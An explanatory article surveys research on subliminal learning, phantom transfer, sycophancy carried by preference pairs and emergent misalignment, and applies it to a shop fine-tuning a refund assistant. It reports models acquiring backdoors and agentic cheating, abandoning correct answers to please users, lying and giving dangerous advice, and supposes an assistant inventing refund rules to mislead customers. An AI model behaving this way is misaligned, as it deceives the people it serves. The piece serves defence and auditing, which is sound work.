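Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that Cloud and colleagues passed on misaligned behaviour this way, as well as a harmless preference for owls. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), student models acquired better letter counting, a backdoor (behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger) and a tendency to cheat in tasks where the model acts as an agent. These results depended heavily on the exact setup. The effect also occurs when the data is code or written reasoning rather than numbers.

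Cloud and colleagues had language models examine the data for the trait, but the models did not find it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, point out that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the effect. The signal therefore seems to lie in fine details of the sequence, not in a few "owl numbers" that a reviewer could learn to recognise.

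### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose the teacher and student both start with the same parameters, θ₀, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change, εΔ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some prompt change when its parameters change. The prompt can be about anything. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about

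εJΔ.

The student now takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is

ηεJᵀJΔ.

To see whether the step moves the student towards the teacher, take its inner product with Δ:

Δ · (ηεJᵀJΔ) = ηε‖JΔ‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher. If the trait has any effect on the outputs, the student moves closer. If the teacher's change came from a training step that increased its preference for owls, the student's step slightly increases that preference too, even though its prompts contain only numbers.

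If the student starts from a different model, its own matrix K replaces the first J, and the inner product becomes ηε(KΔ)·(JΔ), which can be positive or negative. The student can still learn to copy the numbers, but there is no reason to expect that doing so will also give it the teacher's trait.

The theorem covers only a small first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee the direction of later steps, especially when the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a full training run on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same point and learned only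 to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

The student then recognised 55% of real digits, averaged over 100 runs, although it had never trained on one. Its training steps pointed only very slightly towards digit recognition, and only 78% of them did so at all. When the researchers removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, but the student matched the spare outputs just as well.

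In language models, the shared structure seems to consist partly of accidental connections. Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights, which made the transfer of animal preferences 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. If the transfer depended on meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine, the noise should have weakened it.

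*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found a more specific mechanism. A system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and training a student on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar shift. Removing that direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. The same concept has different directions in different models, which would explain why a student from another model family usually does not pick up the preference.

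### How easily the effect disappears

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass traits reliably from teacher to student. They trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and included the model's default system prompt in every example. At one LoRA rank, the trained student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same system prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. They also found that transfer was strongest at medium ranks, and found no transfer when they trained all the weights.

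Feng and colleagues corrected the last finding. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank increased. Training all the weights could also transfer the preference, but needed orders of magnitude more data. Adding distinct examples strengthened transfer, but repeating the same ones did not have the same result. Penalties that keep a student close to its starting point, a common way to prevent side effects, also strengthened transfer.

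The effect may therefore be fragile in general but less so in ordinary commercial fine-tuning. A shop would probably use LoRA and would train and run its assistant with the same system prompt. If its teacher and student were also the same model, it would meet most of the known conditions for the effect.

Ordinary replies can also carry traits, in a variant called phantom transfer. A teacher with a preference, such as a liking for the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests, and then rules and a judge given the preference remove answers that hint at it. Feng and colleagues report that the preference still transfers, and that earlier researchers found it could transfer to students from other model families. However, later work found that people and judges could often identify faint traces of it in the answers. Refund replies resemble these answers more than lists of numbers, so their hidden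 signals may be easier to find but also harder to confine to one model family.

### Traits that pass through preferences

A model that judges training data can transmit a trait to a student model without writing any of the text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of the same model with a preference for cats chose between them. Training the student on those choices raised its preference for cats, and training it on the reversed choices lowered that preference. The results were weaker and less consistent for some other animals.

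Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect when a judge's scores served as the reward, detecting it in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small. They typically changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by several percent, and usually did not change which animal the student chose. Kim and Choi found no transfer with judges from the other model family.

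Real training can produce much larger changes. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model with public training data. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user dispute its answers. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after training on preference pairs.

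Nothing in the pairs seemed to teach the student model to give in to users. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. A user corrected a fact in just 11, and none of those showed the assistant giving up a correct answer. The cause was apparently the choice of teacher models. In about half of the data, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred reply and a tiny one wrote every rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to users, so training the student to prefer its style also taught the student to give in.

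Reversing the labels in that half supports this explanation. Training on the original labels produced a rate of 35%, and training on the reversed labels produced 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. The teachers and student came from different model families, so the subliminal learning theorem does not explain this result.

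Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone caused less than half as large an increase. A team that trains on preference pairs can reduce the risk by having the same model write both replies, one with the policy in its prompt and one without. The replies would then differ mainly in whether they follow the policy.

### From insecure code to bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

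Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model misbehave broadly in the original tests. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem, and Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learned from the ill intent that the unrequested flaws implied.

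*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found that common remedies can hide the problem. The researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless chats, or on insecure code first and harmless chats afterwards. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a detail that resembled the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

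| Model and training data | Ordinary questions | Questions that resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chats | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, secure code | near 0% | near 0% |

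Even a mixture with 5% insecure code produced some misaligned answers to the second kind of question. In another experiment, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this mixture gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

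A third remedy is to add a line to the training prompts that asks for or permits the bad behaviour. This also reduced misalignment on ordinary questions, but prompts with similar wording, even harmless ones, could bring it back. Training on the model's own replies or including written reasoning helped but did not fully solve the problem.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more prone to it. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. When a developer could not save intermediate versions, a lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

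Superficial features of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but that this effect depended largely on the length of the replies. The model's earlier training may also contribute. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly.

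### Why a small labelling error can matter

Suppose the shop's teacher model wrongly treats sale items as non-refundable. In 40 of the 2,000 examples (2%), it cites the policy to refuse a customer a refund on a faulty sale kettle. The other examples may include few or no correct replies about sale items to contradict these 40.

The assistant will most likely learn to refuse refunds on sale items. But it could also learn from the same examples to invent a rule whenever a refund would cost the shop money, and then mislead customers about warranties and delivery charges as well. It might do this only when a message mentions a sale, and held-out tests without sale items would then not reveal the problem.

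The broader lesson is much less certain than the narrow one, because insecure code and poisoned recipes are plainly harmful, while a mistaken refusal looks like an honest error. The control with requested insecure code suggests that apparent intent matters. The narrow lesson is serious enough on its own, since the same share of contradictory examples undid the training of Baines and colleagues' AI clerk. The shop should therefore judge an error by its cause as well as its share of the data.

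### Choosing and testing the teacher

Using a teacher from a different model family is the simplest defence against subliminal learning, but the protection is incomplete. The theorem no longer applies, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of the other family. However, Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models even through numbers, and Qwen teachers made the OLMo model sycophantic. Hu and colleagues found that preference data selected with the help of a biased model could pass that model's trait to unrelated students.

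It can be hard to tell whether two models are related, because companies often build products on open models and may not name them. Using a teacher from a different family also has a drawback, since a student may learn more easily from text in its own style, as Claude Sonnet 4 may have done in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. A teacher from another family is probably still the better choice for the shop, because a refund policy is easy to learn and the style of the replies matters little.

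Before the teacher writes any data, the team should test it with the system prompt it will have while writing, whatever model family it comes from. Blank, Ying and colleagues' results show that such tests can predict a student's behaviour. As they did, the shop could ask each candidate teacher factual questions and object to its correct answers. It could then avoid any model that often gives in. When two models write preference pairs, the team should test both, because the difference in how often they give in matters more than either rate alone.

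These tests can find only the traits that someone thinks to look for, and the student's trait may differ slightly from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students of teachers with a favourite colour often came to favour a similar colour instead. Likewise, some of Nief and colleagues' wolf students named the wolverine. An audit that searched only for the exact trait would have missed these cases.

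### Auditing the student

A behavioural audit is a check for changes in a model's behaviour that the training data should not have caused. The shop could ask the original model and the trained one the same few hundred questions, on subjects from medical advice to what to do on a boring journey. If the trained model behaves worse on a subject the data never mentioned, the team should suspect the data. A third model, trained on the same cases with replies from a different teacher, would help show whether the change came from the teacher or from fine-tuning in general.

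Some of the audit questions should resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues' models passed the ordinary tests but failed when a question included a detail from the training data. Nief and colleagues' student models lost most of their preference for wolves when the system prompt changed. The shop should therefore run its audit under the system prompt it will use with customers, and place general questions inside messages about refunds, receipts and opened boxes.

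A clean audit does not rule out a trigger that nobody tried or a behaviour that is rare. If a model gives a misaligned answer 0.41% of the time, as GPT-4o did after 10,000 harmless chats, an audit with 300 relevant questions has about a 29% chance (0.9959³⁰⁰) of finding no misaligned answers.

### Looking inside the data and the model

Interpretability methods try to find a trait without knowing in advance what it is. Given a dataset, Hu and colleagues' method searches for the system prompt that would make the replies most probable, on the assumption that the teacher's actual prompt will fit them best. It first finds a string of numbers that works as a prompt, then has the model put it into words, and keeps the sentences that best fit the data.

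The method produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. It also found the trait in data that had not changed the student model, so a team could use it to spot a problem before training. On randomly chosen preference data, it almost always returned generic prompts, which suggests that false alarms are rare.

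The method is less suited to policy data because a single prompt tends to describe only the strongest pattern in a dataset. For the shop, it would describe the refund policy and could miss a slight tendency to flatter customers. The method did recover traits from mixtures of biased and unrelated data, which is encouraging, but Hu and colleagues tested only datasets that they had built to contain a hidden trait.

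Hadley and Gultepe tried a simpler check, examining how the data would change the model's internal activity. The check revealed the trait when they had biased the teacher by altering its activity directly. This result is of limited use to the shop because its teacher will have a written prompt.

Other methods examine the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a trait from the LoRA adapter alone, by comparing the adapter with the directions that represent words in the original model. The method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* identifies subliminal transfer and blocks it without harming performance on the intended task. Researchers have developed these methods mainly on traits they planted themselves, so a clean result is weak evidence that a student lacks kinds of traits they have never planted.

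Blocking a trait during training is also harder than slowing it down. Kitkana and Arora tried a published remedy that keeps the student close to its original outputs early in training, then gradually relaxes that constraint. Their digit student still reached 49% accuracy, compared with 55% without the remedy. Removing the relevant part of each training step worked, but they had to know the trait in advance.

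### Tracing a bad batch

Someone may also tamper with training data deliberately, so a team should know where each batch came from and who could change it. The records kept for each example also help trace accidental flaws. The team cannot tell from them whether a batch is bad or how an outside company trained the teacher. But once an audit finds a problem, the team can use them to remove one teacher's examples, retrain, and see whether the problem goes away.

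Searching for individual bad examples may not be enough. Blank, Ying and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of OLMo's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, choosing the ones that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy, but this had little effect because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. A team with this problem has to replace all the data that came from a given teacher or pair of teachers.

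It should then start again from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Training the flawed model further on good examples is quicker, but in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment the model still gave some misaligned answers after 10,000 of them. For the shop, starting again would mean regenerating some of its 2,000 replies and repeating a short training run.
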